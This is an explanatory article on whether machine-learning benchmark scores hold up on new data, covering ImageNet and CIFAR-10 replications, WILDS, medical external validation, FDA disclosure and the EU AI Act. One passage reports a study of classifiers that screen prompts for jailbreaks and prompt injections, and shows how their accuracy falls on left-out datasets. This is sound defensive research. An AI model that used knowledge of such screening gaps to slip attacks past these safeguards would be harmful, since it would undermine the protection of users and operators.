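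For ImageNet, the researchers went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and took pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. They showed these in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers ticked the pictures that contained a named object, and the share of workers who ticked a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both. They then chose ten new pictures for each class, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

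Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | A standard deep network (ResNet) | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner | 56.5% | 44.0% |
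| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Under the more lenient rule that counts a model as correct if any of its top five guesses is right, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the new data. The winner of the 2013 competition had scored 89%, so the drop equalled about five years of progress.

The ranking of the models barely changed, however. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell to third, behind models with almost the same score. Anyone who chose a model using the old test sets would have chosen well but overestimated its accuracy.

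### Had developers tuned their models to the old tests?

Chance can't explain the drops, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way. The remaining explanations are that years of tuning fitted the models to the old test images, or that the new images are harder.

If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost more, since their developers had had more chances to tune. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. A straight line fitted the results well on both test sets:

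CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, so better models tended to lose fewer points on the new images. This doesn't mean that they handled the new images better, because a model with few errors can lose few points even when its error rate grows by a large factor. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features model less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

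Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of difficulty that avoids this problem. Suppose that the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all images gives:

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

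Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier should lose the same amount on this scale. The three CIFAR-10 models in the table lose 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, and the three ImageNet models lose 0.36, 0.31 and 0.32.

We would expect these nearly equal losses if the new images were simply harder. In that case, the slope of 1.69 is mostly an effect of the ceiling at 100%. The argument against tuning still holds, because heavily tuned models should have lost clearly more on this scale too, and they didn't. However, Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison couldn't detect.

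*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports the same explanation. It scores images by how much they confuse models and finds that shifted test sets contain more confusing images, which accounts for much of the drop in accuracy.

The most direct evidence that difficulty matters comes from two more ImageNet test sets that Recht and colleagues built from the same pool of Flickr pictures. They checked all the pictures by hand and removed wrong labels. The three sets differ only in how often workers had ticked their pictures.

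| How they chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original ImageNet pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The pictures with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 14 points, as much as the whole spread in scores among the convolutional networks (the standard image models of the time) developed after AlexNet. A data-cleaning decision that few papers would mention could therefore change a score as much as several years of model research.

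### Why the new ImageNet pictures were harder

The matched set's results are puzzling because its pictures had a slightly higher selection frequency than the originals, 0.73 against 0.71, and so should have been slightly easier. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the discrepancy to the matching step.

About ten workers saw each picture, which gives only a rough estimate of its true selection frequency, the share of workers who would tick it if very many saw it. Suppose two pictures each get eight ticks out of ten. One is from ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered out doubtful pictures, so its true frequency is probably above 80%. The other comes straight from Flickr, where doubtful pictures are common, so its true frequency is probably below 80%.

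Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. These fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

They also calculate the size of the effect in a simplified case where the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. With n workers per picture, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended frequencies, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, the rest makes up 29% of the set with ten workers per picture and 9% with forty.

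To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new pictures were harder to recognise after all. Both figures were higher than before, probably because only workers with a good record could take part this time. Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted the new pictures to match the selection frequencies of the originals, using increasingly careful corrections for the remaining noise.

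| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Match on the new measurements | 5.7 points |
| Also remove bias with the jackknife, a standard method that recomputes the result with one worker left out at a time | 4.6 points |
| Instead fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

The slope of the line also fell from 1.13 to 1.01, so a one-point gain on the old pictures now went with a gain of about one point on the new ones.

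The new workers were different people working under slightly different conditions, which might have affected the result. But the bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers tick pictures more readily than others, and the correction doesn't account for the noise this adds. Two groups of workers had also approved the original pictures, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while only one group had approved the new ones. Real differences between the pictures, or some tuning to the old test set, might account for the rest.

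Engstrom and colleagues make a convincing case that most of the ImageNet drop came from a flaw in the replication. This supports the old ranking and claims about ImageNet-like pictures. It is weaker evidence of how a model will perform in use, because users' photographs aren't first screened by a vote of ten people. According to both papers, accuracy depends heavily on how recognisable the pictures are, and a benchmark's makers determine that when they choose which pictures to keep.

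The accuracies in these studies are out of date, but the new ImageNet pictures are still difficult for some models. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 72% on them, as high as the best model of 2019. The models averaged only 23% on the pictures selected as hard based on other models' mistakes. They averaged 45% on the hard pictures whose labels the researchers had verified, so part of the apparent difficulty came from wrong labels.

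### Conditions left out of training

In both replications, the researchers tried to keep the conditions the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tests how models perform when conditions change. In its ten datasets, the test cases come from cameras, hospitals, countries or users absent from the training data, or the score depends on the group on which the model performs worst.

A drop in score on new data can reflect harder pictures as well as unfamiliar conditions, and comparing the scores alone doesn't separate the two effects. Suppose a developer trains a model to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields, then compares its scores on other European photographs and on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads there are harder to pick out, and even a model trained on North American photographs would score lower on them.

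Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data:

drop = (score on new conditions after training that included them) − (score on the same test cases after training that left them out)

This requires many labelled cases from the new conditions, and for most of the datasets they had to settle for something weaker.

| Task | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions or worst group | What they compared |
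|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads in photographs | Accuracy, averaged over locations and times | 63.3% | 49.6% | Two training sets, same test conditions |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Two training sets, same test conditions |
| Animals in wildlife-camera photographs | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Familiar and new cameras |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | Familiar hospitals and a new one |
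| Toxic online comments | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% | All comments and the worst group |

Only the first two rows follow the recommended method. The wildlife comparison is still fairly reliable, because the dataset has 323 cameras and the researchers divided them at random, so the new cameras should be about as hard as the familiar ones. The tumour comparison is less reliable, because the dataset has only five hospitals and the one held out for testing could have been unusually difficult.

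The comment classifier had high overall accuracy but did poorly on comments that mention certain demographic groups. Its training data included every group, so new conditions don't explain the 36-point gap. Koh and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70% by training a model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handled worst. This type of model can therefore classify at least some of the comments that the original got wrong.

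Changes in conditions can also combine. In the satellite images, the gap between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years than the training images. An evaluator who checked regions and years separately would have missed it.

These results are from 2021 and used the standard networks of the time, so they can't be used to estimate the drops in today's models. They also don't show how often new conditions cause trouble, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They examined but left out other datasets that had real changes in conditions and little or no drop, including street scenes from different places and product reviews from different categories.

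One of the omitted datasets, which records pedestrian stops by New York police, shows why the method of comparison matters. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. But training models specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, so unfamiliar conditions were not the cause. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

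### Does a better score predict a better score elsewhere?

If new conditions lower every model's score by a predictable amount, developers can still use the familiar test set to choose between models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how predictable the drop is. In each experiment, the researchers trained many models on one dataset, tested them on both familiar and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other on the probit (Φ⁻¹) scale. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks.

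The R² in the following table is the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line explains.

| Training data | New test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
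| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the type of network, its settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on new data, but hardly ever off it.

The tumour slides were an exception. Among models with about 95% accuracy in familiar hospitals, accuracy in the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. A developer who used scores from familiar hospitals to choose between these models would be choosing almost at random. Since some models reached 95% on the new hospital's slides, those slides can't have been too hard in themselves, which was the doubt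 about the WILDS comparison.

Another exception arose when Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, and R² fell to 0.44. R² was 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs, with neighbouring pixels changing together.

They give a theoretical reason why a line might appear at all. Suppose there are two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. In the new data, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier:

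Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

The error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so it is small for images with thousands of pixels. The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. If the data shift in a direction the classifier relies on, the linear relationship may not hold.

Even a perfect line doesn't replace a test in the new conditions, because finding its slope and height normally takes labelled cases from those conditions. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) discusses a shortcut that needs no such labels. It uses agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer. When accuracies follow a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow the same line, so developers can estimate its slope and height from unlabelled data. But when the training data contained a misleading correlation,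 accuracy on the different subgroups formed a crescent instead of a line, and agreement formed another crescent above it, so an evaluator relying on agreement would overestimate accuracy.

### When a better score goes with a worse one

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that the models with the best scores in familiar conditions can do worst in new ones. They attribute this to models memorising wrong labels.

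Suppose a few features of the data determine the right answer and many others are irrelevant. Because the relevant features point to the right answer, a model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by giving weight to irrelevant features that happen to distinguish it. This may do little damage on familiar data, but if the irrelevant features change in new conditions, these small weights can add up to a wrong answer.

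Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. They assume that the new conditions change only the irrelevant features. For a case that the classifier correctly labelled positive in familiar conditions:

P(wrong in new conditions) ≥ 1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. γ is how strongly the change pushes against those weights, and σ is its random spread. C is the highest total the classifier gives to any positive case. The result holds if C is at most kτγ.

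For example, if τ, M and σ are 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 5, the chance of an error is at least 47% with 20 irrelevant features. With 100, an error is practically certain. More training data can make this worse if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because the model then has more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data.

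The theorem assumes that the change pushes against the classifier's weights, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is. Sanyal and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with images. In one, they trained networks to tell digits below 5 from the others. The colour of each digit gave a misleading hint, and some of the training labels were flipped. Every network was trained until it fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The new data had clean labels and less informative colours. Networks that did better on familiar data also did better on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

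The second experiment used satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | Relation between familiar and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No, for instance because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

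The reversal needed noisy labels, memorisation and a misleading hint together. The researchers added the hint on purpose, and the label noise had a probability of 50%, much more than most developers would tolerate. The reversal is probably rare in carefully labelled data. However, developers who collect labels automatically from the web and train until the model makes no errors on the training data have some reason to worry, and a random split won't reveal the problem.

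### Leaving out whole datasets

Developers who have data from several sources can test on new conditions without collecting more data. They train on all sources but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this for each source.

Network engineers have similar reasons to test across sources when they try to identify which service an encrypted connection is using. Researchers report almost perfect scores for many published methods. In *One Task to Rule Them All*, Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) exchanged models and datasets between three earlier papers and found that each model did unusually well on the dataset from its own paper. They then trained classifiers on traffic from one large network and tested them on traffic from another, keeping the task identical. The best results were between 30% and 40%. The near-perfect scores come from other tasks and datasets, so this isn't a measured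 drop in the sense of WILDS, but it does show that those scores are a poor guide to performance on a new network.

Security researchers have the same problem with classifiers that screen text sent to a language model for harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI system processes). Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He classified the prompts using logistic regression on the internal numbers that a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, computes while processing each one.

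| How Fomin tested the classifier | ROC area |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from datasets used in training | 0.997 |
| Cross-validation (five random parts, each left out in turn) | 0.996 |
| Whole datasets left out in turn | 0.912 |

The last two rows make the better comparison because both methods test the classifier on the whole collection, which keeps the test data fixed, as Koh and colleagues recommend. The held-out prompts came from only six datasets. With three other language models in place of Llama, the area under the ROC curve fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points out of 100.

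The consequences are clearer in the results for single datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its held-out prompts | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (ordinary office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (half malicious, half harmless) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Safeguard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. A company that trusted the first column would expect the classifier to flag fewer than one in a hundred of its harmless emails. If those emails were as unlike the training data as Enron's were in the second test, the classifier would flag about one in six.

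One likely reason for the gap is that the classifier partly learns to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a prompt's style often reveals its label. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from, and it did so with up to 96.6% accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, since the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Removing the 14 features he had identified as shortcuts changed the area under the ROC curve by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information.

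Fomin tried standard remedies such as reweighting the training prompts and removing the directions in the data that best identify which dataset a prompt came from. The seven remedies changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing those directions raised accuracy on one left-out dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4 points, which suggests that the signs of an attack overlap with those of a particular dataset.

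The average of 0.912 does not reliably predict how well the classifier will perform on any single new source. With Llama, the classifier found 98.9% of the attacks in a left-out dataset of injections against AI agents, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in another left-out dataset. With Qwen 3.5 2B, the smallest of the four models, it found none of the attacks against agents.

The result also depends on which datasets a developer has. If their makers all used similar methods, a left-out dataset will still resemble the training data, and the measured gap will be too small. If the datasets differ greatly from real traffic, the measured gap could be too large or too small. A fixed collection of prompts also can't measure how well the classifier handles attackers who adapt their prompts to it.

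## Do medical models keep their accuracy at new hospitals, and is test coverage reported?

In medicine, the usual check on a test score is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or source that wasn't used to build it. The new data often come from another hospital, with its own patients, scanners and record-keeping.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 published studies from 2015 to April 2021 that tested algorithms for diagnosing disease from medical images on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 (81%) scored lower on the outside data than on their developers' own data. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the full breakdown in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

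| Change in score on outside data (scale of 0 to 1) | Share of algorithms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1.1% | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 46.5% | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 24.4% | 21 |

Scores on the outside test sets fell by at least 0.05 in 42 cases and rose by that much in only four. These test sets were much smaller than the development sets, which made their scores noisy, but chance can't explain the imbalance because noise would have produced about as many large rises as large falls.

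Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with a larger fall in accuracy, so a hospital can't tell from a study's design which algorithms will stay accurate. Their sample may also be too favourable, because developers whose algorithm fails elsewhere have less reason to publish the result, and many never test theirs elsewhere.

### Checking a newer review

More recent studies seem to show smaller falls. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and reported a median fall of about 0.03 in the area under the ROC curve (AUC). But only six studies met the review's criteria, and its table gives AUC on both internal and external data for only four of them.

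A study of recurrent nasopharyngeal cancer is also mislabeled in the review's table as a study of prostate cancer. Suleman and colleagues write that specificity often fell more than recall, but their figures show this for only one of the four studies that reported both measures.

| Task | Recall, inside | Recall, outside | Specificity, inside | Specificity, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or normal (chest CT) | 87.9% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
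| Prostate cancer (MRI) | 96% | 95% | 68% | 67% |
| Recurrent nasopharyngeal cancer (MRI) | 79.5% | 74.3% | 91% | 92.8% |
| Neck fracture (CT) | 85% | 86% | 94% | 70% |

Specificity rose in two of the studies. The claim that it falls depends only on the neck-fracture detector, which Harper and colleagues tested on 50 scans with a fracture and 50 without. Its specificity of 70% means 15 false alarms among the 50 scans without a fracture. The Wilson interval runs from 56% to 81%, so specificity very likely fell, though by an uncertain amount.

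The patients in the outside set were older, and many of the misclassified scans showed advanced wear of the spine. *SpineMAE*, a later paper on the same task, gives the detector's ROC area as 0.95 on the original data and 0.85 on the outside data. The detector therefore ranked the outside scans less accurately, and changing the threshold could not have fully restored its performance. Adding this study to the other four raises the median fall in ROC area from about 0.03 to 0.04.

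### Seven prize-winning models in one emergency department

The fracture detector came from a 2022 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, Hu, Patel and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of seven prize-winning models from the competition. They used the 1,828 neck scans that a Toronto trauma centre took of adult emergency patients over one year. They set each model's threshold on competition data and left it unchanged.

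| Average of the seven models | Competition test set | Toronto, without contrast agent | Toronto, with contrast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a fracture | 45.9% | 4.2% | 14.5% |
| ROC area | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 87.2% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Precision | 93.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% |

The competition's organisers had removed scans with contrast agent, a dye that makes blood vessels visible, along with scans blurred by movement and scans of patients who had had neck surgery. On the Toronto scans with contrast agent, the models raised many more false alarms, and in over half of these false alarms the image region that most influenced the models contained a blood vessel. On scans without contrast agent, specificity hardly changed, but the models missed a third of the fractures.

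The Toronto hospital had supplied scans of other patients to the competition, so it wasn't new to the models. Much of the fall was therefore probably caused by how the scans were chosen. The organisers had asked each hospital for equal numbers of scans with and without fractures and let it decide how to find them. The scans a hospital contributes to a curated test set can differ greatly from those its emergency department sees in a year.

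Precision fell mostly because fractures were much rarer in Toronto. Even if the models had kept their recall and specificity from the competition, their precision on the scans without contrast agent would have been only about 40%.

The competition scores were also little help in choosing between the winners. Their areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 in the competition, but in Toronto they ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 on the scans without contrast agent, and recall ranged from 31% to 80%. On the tumour slides in WILDS, models with nearly equal scores at familiar hospitals showed a similar spread at new ones.

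A specialist reviewed 116 false alarms and found that ten were fractures the hospital's radiologists had missed, so the labels were wrong in those cases. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models still performed well and deserved further study as an aid to radiologists. That conclusion is reasonable for the models as a group, but not for the one that found fewer than a third of the fractures on scans without contrast agent.

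### Lupus and Parkinson's disease

Reviews of other diseases also found a wide range of results. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies of models that detect lupus, an autoimmune disease, or its effects on the kidneys or brain. Only nine included external validation.

| Studies | Average recall | Average specificity |
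|---|---|---|
| 20 with internal tests only | 92% | 94% |
| 9 with external validation | 90% | 92% |

The averages are close, but the two rows describe different models, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy any one model lost. Results also varied widely between studies. Wang and colleagues calculated 95% prediction intervals, which estimate the range in which the true result of a new, similar study would fall. For the externally validated studies, this range was 32% to 99% for recall and 53% to 99% for specificity. A hospital considering another model of this kind therefore learns very little from an average recall of 90%.

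*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of models that use voice recordings, handwriting, brain scans and other data to detect Parkinson's disease. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies tested their model on a different group of patients, site or dataset. Ten of these gave comparable scores for inside and outside data. The score fell in eight and rose in two.

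| Data | Measure | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity of the brain | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Markers in body fluids | ROC area | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Voice recordings | ROC area | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The largest fall in accuracy was 29 percentage points, for a model that used brain scans. Pinto Neto and Pinho point out that these ten studies can't provide a typical figure for the fall, because they are few and the researchers chose to report both scores. Pinto Neto and Pinho also picked most of their 264 studies by citation count.

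Some of the outside test sets were weak. Two contained only 42 and 73 scans. Another contained only people with Parkinson's disease, so it could measure how many patients the model found but not how many healthy people it would wrongly flag. Almost all of the 264 models had learned to separate people who already had a diagnosis from people without one, but a diagnostic test would be most useful for people with early or doubtful symptoms. Testing at a second hospital with similar patients can't reveal the resulting spectrum bias.

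### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, built a model that warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis. According to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, more than half of US hospitals had deployed the model.

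In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 1,000 such stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 180 patients, including about 23 of those with sepsis, and miss the other 47. Picking 180 patients at random would find about 13 of the 70. A flagged patient would have roughly a one in eight chance of having sepsis, less than twice the average patient's chance.

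Part of the gap between the two evaluations may come from differences in how they defined sepsis and when they judged it to have begun. The timing matters for a warning system because an alert that arrives after doctors have started treatment can be scored as a success without helping anyone.

In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model. The company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training may well help, but it gives each hospital a different model. A good result at one hospital no longer describes the model at another, so each hospital needs its own test set.

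### How much can another hospital show?

A second hospital is one new condition, however many patients it contributes. The formula behind the rule of three shows how little this proves. Suppose a developer draws k hospitals at random and the model does well at all of them. The 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would do badly is:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Hospitals tested, all with good results | Upper bound on the share of hospitals with bad results |
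|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The situation is usually worse than this, because developers don't choose hospitals at random. They work with hospitals that have digital records, research staff and an interest in the product. Testing more patients from the same hospital narrows the interval around that hospital's result but doesn't change these bounds.

An external test set may also be skewed. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* mentions that one of the studies Yu and colleagues reviewed used a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples as an external test set. An RSNA summary of the review advises caution when an algorithm scores higher on external data, because the cause may be data leakage or an unrepresentative test set.

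A lower score is also hard to interpret, because the new hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose. The reviews of medical models mostly compare one model's scores on two different sets of patients. Unlike Koh and colleagues' method, this comparison can't separate the effect of harder cases from the effect of unfamiliar conditions. For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, the cause of a lower score matters less than the score itself, and the most useful evidence is a test on a random sample of the hospital's own recent cases.

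### What makers of medical devices disclose

A hospital that can't run its own test needs to know who the maker's test patients were to judge whether they resemble its own patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it allows on the market, and two groups of researchers have counted what these summaries contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

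| Information in the public summary | Devices up to July 2023 | Devices from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% | – |
| Number of sites | 18.4% | – |
| Recall | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Specificity | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Results or checks for separate groups of patients | 8.7% | – |
| Demographic characteristics | 4.5% | 45.8% (sex, race or ethnicity) |
| Sex | – | 43.5% |
| Race or ethnicity | – | 15.5% |

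(A dash means that the researchers gave no figure for that item. Some devices on the FDA's list, such as scanners, don't make a diagnosis, so recall and specificity may not apply to them.)

The apparent rise in demographic reporting from 4.5% to 45.8% is misleading because the two research groups seem to have counted different things. Lin and colleagues found 49 devices whose makers had compared results by sex, but counted only 31 as reporting demographic characteristics. For those 31, they describe only the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, so their category was probably much narrower than Almarie and colleagues' count of sex, race or ethnicity.

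Comparing only the reporting of race and ethnicity is fairer. Almarie and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 3.6% of the devices authorised up to 2023 reported them, compared with 15.5% in 2024. About five in six summaries therefore still don't mention race or ethnicity. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of the more recent devices in their sample came with an assessment of possible bias, up from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021.

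The tests that makers did describe were often small, with a median of 300 patients and a median of four sites. A group that makes up 5% of a 300-patient sample contributes 15 patients, and fewer still will have the disease. Even if a maker reported recall for this group, the estimate would be very imprecise.

Clinical trials fill few of the gaps. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, and found registered trials for 34. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for any patient subgroup. Five reported them by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Trials also left out whole groups. For example, 42% of heart device trials excluded pregnant women, although doctors may well use these devices on them in an emergency.

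The search may have missed some trials, because it relied on links in the FDA's summaries. Makers can also give the FDA information that the public summary leaves out, so a test may have been done even if its figure is missing. Without that figure, a hospital can't check the test's coverage.

### Which requirements are binding?

Most of the detailed standards for test sets are advisory. In the United States, makers need the FDA's permission to sell a medical device. In Lin and colleagues' sample, 97% of devices got it through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and the older device may have had little testing.

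In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice, which include using representative datasets and monitoring models after release. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers explain how their test data represent the device's intended patients and report performance for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a maker that ignores it risks questions and delays during the review.

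Researchers have published more specific recommendations, all of them voluntary.

- Recommendations for pathology test sets (2022), from a committee of developers, pathologists and researchers, ask developers to define the full range of images that a product will meet and to cover its sources of variation, such as tissue preparation and scanners. They also discuss how to handle rare kinds of case.
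- The STANDING Together recommendations (2024), from an international group, are about health datasets in general. They ask the makers of a dataset to document who is in it and who may be missing, and ask its users to check how well a model works for groups at risk of harm.
- DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies, recommends planning studies that test a system across sites and groups of patients, according to Suleman and colleagues.

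Developers can ignore such advice unless a journal requires them to follow it before publishing their paper, or a hospital before buying their product.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used. Developers must identify any gaps in the data that would prevent them from complying. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale.

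Article 10 doesn't yet apply to these devices. The Act, as passed in 2024, would apply it to them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest.

The article sets no minimum number of patients, sites or cases per group. It also leaves unclear whether "representative" means having the same mix of people as the intended population or covering every relevant group. Its reference to the setting of use suggests that a maker who tests a device only in German university hospitals would have trouble justifying its sale to rural clinics in Romania. The maker would have to argue how much evidence from such clinics is enough, and the assessors would judge that argument.

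## How can a test set be checked for gaps?

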